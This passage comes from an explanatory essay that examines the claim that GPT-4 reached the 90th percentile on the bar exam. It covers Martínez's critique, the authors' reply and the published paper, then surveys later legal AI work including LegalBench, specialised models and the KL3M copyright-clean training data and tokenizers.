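These estimates combine a national average with the failure rate of a single state, so the real standard deviation could be somewhat different, but the results do not depend much on it. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile of first-timers and the 49th of those who passed, and 40 would put it at the 60th and 41st. GPT-4 would reach the 90th percentile of first-timers only if the standard deviation were about 8 points, and then fewer than 1% of first-timers would fail in New York. Martínez originally estimated the standard deviation from the Illinois July chart instead, which put GPT-4 at the 63rd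 percentile of first-timers.

The 15th-percentile figure for writing is less secure. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can pass with weak essays and a strong MBE, and GPT-4 would be most likely to outscore those candidates in writing. Martínez admits that the assumption is implausible, but argues that it would overstate one half about as much as it understates the other. That does not seem right, because if scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed figure), GPT-4's writing would be at about the 19th percentile of people who passed, while its MBE percentile would hardly change. GPT-4 still wrote worse than most people who passed, if its written score is accurate.

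Martínez also lowers GPT-3.5's rank, from OpenAI's estimate of the 10th percentile to about the 2nd among first-time test-takers. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is therefore about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which he still calls impressive.

### Checking the score itself

Martínez next tested whether GPT-4 had really earned 298 points. He bought official MBE questions and repeated the multiple-choice experiment with the same two prompts, but increased both the number of temperatures and the number of runs per combination from three to five. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly over these 50 runs, compared with the 75.7% that Katz and his co-authors had reported. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference. The replication is good evidence that the original team ran and graded the test correctly, although it does not show whether GPT-4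 had seen the questions in training.

Larger changes to the prompt did affect accuracy. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question", it fell to 70.9%, a scaled MBE score of about 150 and the 64th percentile of first-timers. When he used the best settings and added sample bar questions with explained answers, it rose to 79.5%, a score of about 164 and the 87th percentile. With the same written score, these results would put GPT-4's total between about the 53rd and 68th percentiles. The higher figure is still well below the 90th percentile, and it depends on worked examples, which the original zero-shot test did not allow.

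The written half was harder to check because Martínez compared the paper's grading with the official procedure rather than regrading the answers. He made three objections.

- Official graders receive guidelines and a detailed list of the points each answer should cover. Katz and his co-authors reported no such rubric, and the "good" answers they used for comparison came from Maryland's examiners, who do not give the scores those answers received.
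- Official graders go through standardized training. The authors had legal expertise but reported no training in grading bar exams.
- Official graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare their marks until they agree. The two authors knew that they were grading a language model. The other lawyers who checked their marks saw "blinded samples", but apparently had no rubric or training either.

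These objections barely weaken the claim that GPT-4 passed, but they matter much more for any percentile, because many candidates score near the middle. If the fair average mark was 3.9 out of 6 instead of 4.2, GPT-4 would lose about 9 points, and its written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. An equal error in the other direction would raise the written percentile to about the 62nd. The percentile for the whole exam would range from about the 52nd to the 71st.

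The same uncertainty applies to Martínez's own figures for writing, because he calculated them from the 140 points whose grading he doubts. Nobody knows whether GPT-4 wrote better or worse than the typical July candidate. Trained graders could have settled this by marking its answers mixed in with human ones.

### The authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by their conclusions and the 90th-percentile figure. They called the figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic. They also agreed with Martínez that the lack of published score distributions made it difficult to convert scores to percentiles.

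Their point about the essays could justify a somewhat higher score, but not one at the 90th percentile. For July takers, the 90th percentile is about 320 points, 22 more than GPT-4 had. To earn those points in writing, GPT-4 would have needed an average mark of about 4.9, and its best essay received 5.0. For first-time takers, the 90th percentile is about 331 points, which would have required an average of about 5.2. Katz and Bommarito may instead have meant that they ranked GPT-4 on the MBE alone, but their footnote refers to a "combined score".

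The July 2018 chart is also from before the pandemic and puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile, so the argument about the pandemic does not justify using the February chart. Martínez's estimate for first-timers, which uses an average that the NCBE published in 2022, is even lower. For 298 points to be at the 90th percentile with the same spread of scores, the average first-timer would have to score about 253, a failing score in every UBE state.

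Neither argument answers Martínez's main objection, that most people who take the exam in February are repeat takers. The researchers may well have chosen the chart innocently, since February 2019 was the last sitting before Illinois adopted the UBE, and the footnote is accurate for the people who took that exam. But they should have identified the sitting, and OpenAI should not have turned the result into an unqualified claim about "test takers". OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

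### The published paper

Katz and Bommarito also told Reuters that the final version of their paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding". *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it online on February 26, 2024, a month before Martínez's article came out.

Katz and colleagues list Martínez's working paper among their references, but in the main text they neither defend nor withdraw the 90th-percentile claim, and they do not discuss the difference between the February and July exams. The scores, including the marks for each essay, are the same as in the draft.

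Katz and his coauthors made larger changes to their account of the grading. In the draft, they said they had "assigned preliminary scores" to the essays. In the published paper, they say they assigned the scores "collaboratively", debated each one and tried to be conservative. They now acknowledge that they could not replicate the NCBE's process, which concedes much of Martínez's criticism. They also describe what they sent to other lawyers as "selected samples" instead of "blinded samples", and no longer say that those lawyers reached their assessments independently. Martínez had given them some credit for the blinding, so the published description of this check is weaker than the one he criticized.

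Katz and his co-authors promised in the draft that the final paper would include three practice MBEs, but the published version has results from only one. More exams would have helped show how much of GPT-4's lead over students came from the particular 200 questions used.

The published conclusion is more restrained in places. In the draft, Katz and his co-authors wrote that people had long seen the bar exam as "an insurmountable summit" for language models, and that these models could now meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all US jurisdictions. In the journal version, they call the exam something that "many might consider insurmountable for a computational system" and leave out the comparison with lawyers. They kept their warning that GPT-4 can invent sources and needs human supervision, as well as the last sentence, in which they announce that the "long-awaited legal force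 multiplier is finally here".

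## Katz on the pace of legal AI, and his benchmarks and models since 2023

Katz and his co-authors ended their paper by welcoming a "force multiplier", a tool that lets a lawyer do more work but leaves the lawyer responsible for it. In Illinois Tech's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won’t replace lawyers* (2023), a press release from the week before GPT-4 came out, Katz said that a person who uses such a tool "has a jetpack now". He did not expect AI to replace lawyers, but he thought those who ignored it risked falling behind. He compared it to Westlaw and LexisNexis, the databases lawyers use to look up cases. Lawyers may use them but still have to stand behind the result, so there must be a "human in the loop". Katz also repeated his forecast that a model would pass the exam within 18 months. He probably already knew that GPT-4 had passed, because he announced it eight days later.

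### Who gains, and how fast

Katz promised benefits to both lawyers and clients, but lawyers may benefit without their clients benefiting too. In the first press release, he said that learning to use these tools would be "a very lucrative thing" for lawyers. When he and his colleagues announced the GPT-4 result, almost the same remark appeared with "positive" in place of "lucrative", and Katz emphasized people who previously couldn't afford a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 for a contract and AI halves the time it takes. The lawyer gains if the price stays the same, but the client gains only if competition brings it down.

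Sayash Kapoor, who had written about contamination with Narayanan, doubts that legal costs will fall as far as many people predict. He and his co-authors argue in a research report for Lawfare that the profession's regulations and the adversarial nature of legal disputes may prevent dramatic savings. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit draft twice as many motions, each side has twice as many to answer. Molander, in *Financial Times Recognizes Chicago-Kent Law Professor*, quotes Katz as saying that the profession is "really behind most of the rest of the economy" in using modern technology.

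Katz does not expect AI to replace lawyers soon, and most respondents to a survey published by the National Law Review agree. In the survey, 58.3% rejected the idea that AI would replace entry-level lawyers within five years, while 20.2% thought it likely. These answers are only opinions, and the profession could shrink considerably even if AI does not replace it. In a hypothetical example Katz gave in 2013, software allowed 85 people to do the work of 100.

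Katz has since turned to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without needing approval at each one. His book *Agentic AI in Law and Finance* (2026), written with Michael and Jillian Bommarito, covers what agents are, how to design them and how to govern them. In *Chicago-Kent Professor Daniel Martin Katz Co-Authors New Book*, Molander quotes Katz on "increasingly autonomous systems operating on our behalf" and the need for people to know what that means. The book's coverage of governance suggests he still wants people in control. But the oversight he described in 2023 is harder to apply to agents, because a lawyer can read a memo before sending it, while an agent may have made many choices before anyone looks.

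### Exam questions and lawyers' work

The main objection to the bar exam result is that practicing law differs from answering exam questions. Eliza Mik, a law professor in Hong Kong, argues in *Caveat Lector* that people who equate legal work with producing text overlook why lawyers produce it and how much they need to know to do so. Many real legal questions have several defensible answers, whereas multiple-choice questions have one official answer. Mik quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who said that a machine can tell whether a tennis serve hit the line, but legal decisions "often involve gray areas". She also cites tests from 2023 in which the best models did badly at clerical tasks, such as finding the text at a given line of a witness's deposition.

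Katz concedes part of this. Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, quotes him as saying, "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se". He valued it because it made the change in the technology obvious to people, by showing GPT-4 doing "some tasks that lawyers do" and doing them "marginally better". That is a good reason to choose a famous exam, but it does not show that a high score predicts good legal work.

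Mik also argues that language models cannot understand or reason, because they learn only to predict words. Katz had rejected a similar argument in 2013, when he wrote that a forecasting program has to match outcomes and need not reason like a lawyer. Katz has the better case, at least for forecasts. A client who gets an accurate estimate of a settlement loses nothing if the program lacks understanding. Legal advice is different because it includes reasons, and a client may need to rely on those too.

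Mik's point about checking is stronger. She argues that fluent text discourages people from verifying it, and that less competent users detect fewer errors. Katz's remedy for errors is human oversight, which works best when an experienced lawyer has time to check. It does little for people who consult a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. Katz's hope of wider access therefore depends heavily on lawyers passing their savings on to clients.

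### A survey of the research

Researchers have increasingly tested models on specific legal tasks, and Katz has helped document the trend. In *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023), Hartung, Katz and colleagues surveyed technical papers on software that handles legal language. Their first version covered 2013 to 2022, and a revised version extends to 2024 and includes 932 papers. They went through 21 publication outlets, searched databases and followed citations, and legally trained assistants helped check that each paper belonged. They left out essays and work that relied only on formal logic.

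They sorted the papers by what the software does:

- summarizing documents
- preparing text, for example by translating or anonymizing it
- classifying text, which includes predicting case outcomes
- finding relevant documents or answers
- extracting particular facts or labels
- generating text
- providing resources for other researchers, such as datasets and evaluations

The number of papers per year grew almost sevenfold between 2013 and 2024. Hartung and colleagues describe this as doubling roughly every three years, but sevenfold growth over eleven years is closer to doubling every four. More than a third of the papers appeared after 2022. Almost every paper before 2018 dealt with one kind of task, while more than half of those from 2023 and 2024 combined several. The legal texts were in English in 54% of the papers and in Chinese in 10%, though the survey included only papers written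 in English, which inflates the English share.

In their first version, the researchers had predicted a marked increase in work on generating and summarizing text. Work on generation did increase markedly, but work on summarization grew less. The last category, resources, also rose sharply, mainly because of papers that compare language models with legal experts or test them on existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" is the third most cited paper in the collection, and the most cited when citations are adjusted for a paper's age. Critics also cite the paper, so its citation count reflects attention rather than agreement.

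### LegalBench

LegalBench is second on the age-adjusted list. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) started it with 44 tasks and invited lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. A year later, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) had 162 tasks from 36 sources. They wanted an alternative to tests like the bar exam, which they said do not always represent how people would use a language model. Katz is not among the 40 authors or the people they thank, but two of his co-authors on the GPT-4 paper took part, Shang Gao as an author and Pablo Arredondo by giving feedback.

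The tasks follow the steps that American law schools teach for analyzing a problem: spot the legal issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Guha and colleagues added tasks on interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. Interpretation accounts for 118 of the 162 tasks, and much of it consists of questions about contract clauses.

In one task, the model has to decide which body of law governs a contract. The prompt includes the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of goods, meaning movable things, while the common law covers real estate and services. The prompt then describes Alice agreeing to sell Bob her bike for $50, so the correct answer is the Code. When the researchers test rule application, they also ask for an explanation and grade it separately for errors and for analysis. An answer that only repeats the rule and the right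 conclusion has no errors, but it fails on analysis because it doesn't state that a bike is a good.

The first results are from the summer of 2023. GPT-3.5 is the same model that Katz and Bommarito tested.

| Type of task (average score, %) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting issues | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Recalling rules | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Applying rules: free of errors | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
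| Applying rules: contains analysis | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Reaching conclusions | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Interpreting texts | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Understanding arguments | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

These scores support the objection that exams are a poor guide to practice. GPT-4 scored about 25 percentage points above GPT-3.5's best result on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, but it led by only 2.6 points on LegalBench's interpretation category, the one closest to everyday contract review. The comparison is not exact, because LegalBench prompts included up to eight worked examples, which may have helped the weaker model more. But GPT-4 led by at least 11 points in every other category, so the examples do not seem to have narrowed the gap in general.

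GPT-4 did best when the prompt supplied the rule and worst when it had to recall the law. Lawyers therefore have a reason to give the model the relevant statute or case rather than rely on its memory. This pattern also fits the bar exam results, where GPT-4 did reasonably well on the drafting tasks, which come with a packet of law.

The explanations also show why reaching the right outcome is not enough for legal advice. In one case, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington in federal court for $34,000. A federal court can hear such a case only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court could not hear the case because the claim was too small. But it also wrote that the parties failed the first requirement "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", when that fact meets the requirement. A test of conclusions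 alone would have marked this answer correct. GPT-3.5 reached the right conclusion far more often than it gave an error-free explanation, while for GPT-4 the difference was only about 8 points.

LegalBench leaves out much of what Mik considers difficult about law. It has no long documents and no questions on which reasonable lawyers could disagree, and it concentrates on American law and contracts. It also tests each step of legal analysis separately, while a lawyer has to apply them all to the same facts. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models in the table, so the 2023 scores are now a historical baseline.

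### Does legal training help?

General models such as GPT-4 learn from text of every kind, but smaller models can be trained specifically for legal work, and these did better in an early comparison. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, tested ChatGPT on LexGLUE, a set of seven legal classification tasks that he had published with Katz and others in 2022. On a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed labels, ChatGPT averaged 49.0%, compared with 78.9% for much smaller models trained on each task's data.

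The difference was largest in identifying eight kinds of unfair clause in sentences from websites' terms of service. ChatGPT scored 41% without examples and 65% with eight examples, while the small model scored 96%. Chalkidis concluded that small trained models were the better choice for similar jobs. But he did little to improve his prompts and did not test GPT-4. The trained models also had a large advantage because they had learned how each dataset's creators used its labels.

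A small amount of legal training helps less on bar exam questions. In 2025, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* tested two of Meta's small Llama models on the same practice questions that GPT-4 had answered. The better one, Llama 3, has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its median score across many prompt formats rose from 45% to 54% after training on 20 questions per subject, and training on more questions didn't raise it further. The human average was 67.5%. Llama 3's best run scored 67%, but the highest of many runs on the same test is partly due to luck.

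Much of the improvement had little to do with law. Before training, about 30.5% of Llama 3's responses were so badly formatted that the grading program could not read them. Its average score was 35.8%, so if unreadable responses counted as wrong, its accuracy on the readable ones was:

$$\frac{35.8}{100-30.5}\approx 51.5\%$$

After Llama 3 was trained on 20 questions per subject, fewer than 5% of its responses were unreadable and its average score was 52.5%, so its accuracy on readable responses was at most about 55%. Training mainly taught it to present its answers in a readable form. This is consistent with Bommarito and Katz's experience in 2022, when training GPT-3.5 on 200 bar questions made it perform worse.

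### KL3M

Katz and the Bommaritos took specialization further by building legal models from scratch. Their project, KL3M, comes from 273 Ventures, a company Katz co-founded, and the nonprofit Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA Institute). Their main concern is copyright. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) write that the most fundamental criticism of language models is the questionable way developers collect training text, often from people whose livelihoods the models threaten. They say that practically all existing models use copyrighted material without consent. This is much harsher on the industry than Katz's remarks on GPT-4 in 2023, though he still wants lawyers to use AI.

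For KL3M, they accept a document if it passes any one of three tests, which they apply in order.

1. Copyright never covered it. Federal statutes, court opinions and most other work by US government employees pass this test.
2. It has entered the public domain. They use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, for example, because the copyright on it has expired.
3. Its license allows training without serious restrictions. They reject licenses that forbid commercial use or require anyone who builds on the text to share the result on the same terms.

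Wikipedia fails the third test, although anyone can read it for free. Its license requires credit to the contributors and sharing on the same terms. The team asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a model developer could comply, and the foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. The team left Wikipedia out because a model cannot easily trace each answer to the articles that influenced it.

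By April 2025 the collection had more than 132 million documents and an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. Bommarito and colleagues made the data and the software for collecting it freely available.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings with the US securities regulator | 975.3 | 72% |
| Federal documents from GovInfo | 87.2 | 6% |
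| US patents | 81.6 | 6% |
| EU Official Journal | 52.4 | 4% |
| Published court opinions | 16.7 | 1% |
| United States Code | 0.07 | 0.005% |

Most of the collection is therefore corporate disclosure, not law in the ordinary sense. The company filings depend on the third test, which takes the most legal judgment. They remain under copyright, but the team reasons that securities law and the regulator's terms give the public sufficient rights to them. Counting European and British material as well, about 76% of the tokens depend on this test. The team warns that the UK's Open Government License has restrictions that would complicate training, but it inconsistently accepts British legislation under the same license. The collection probably carries much less legal risk than an ordinary scrape of the web, but the label "copyright-clean" in the paper's title is too strong for most of it.

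The team also built its own tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. "EBITDA", a common measure of company profit, is one token in KL3M's main tokenizer and three in GPT-4o's. Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025), in *KL3M Tokenizers*, report that theirs uses 9% to 17% fewer tokens than those of GPT-4o and Llama 3. They seem to have divided by the wrong number. On the United States Code, KL3M needs 0.3181 tokens per character and GPT-4o needs 0.3716:

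$$\frac{0.3716-0.3181}{0.3716}\approx 14\% \qquad \frac{0.3716-0.3181}{0.3181}\approx 17\%$$

KL3M needs 14% fewer tokens than GPT-4o. Over all the test documents, the saving is about 8%. A legal document of 100,000 characters takes 24,170 tokens with KL3M instead of 26,360 with GPT-4o, so a model can process it with less computation and fit more text into a prompt, though this doesn't show that its legal answers are better.

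The two language models that Bommarito and colleagues name have 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than any open model in the first LegalBench study. The team says they demonstrate that the data can train small, specialized models, but gives no scores for them on legal tasks. KL3M is good evidence that developers can gather a great deal of text without relying on fair use, the legal defense that most of them invoke, but without such scores it is not yet evidence that a specialized legal model can match a general one. The team expects that high-performing models would need additional, licensed text.
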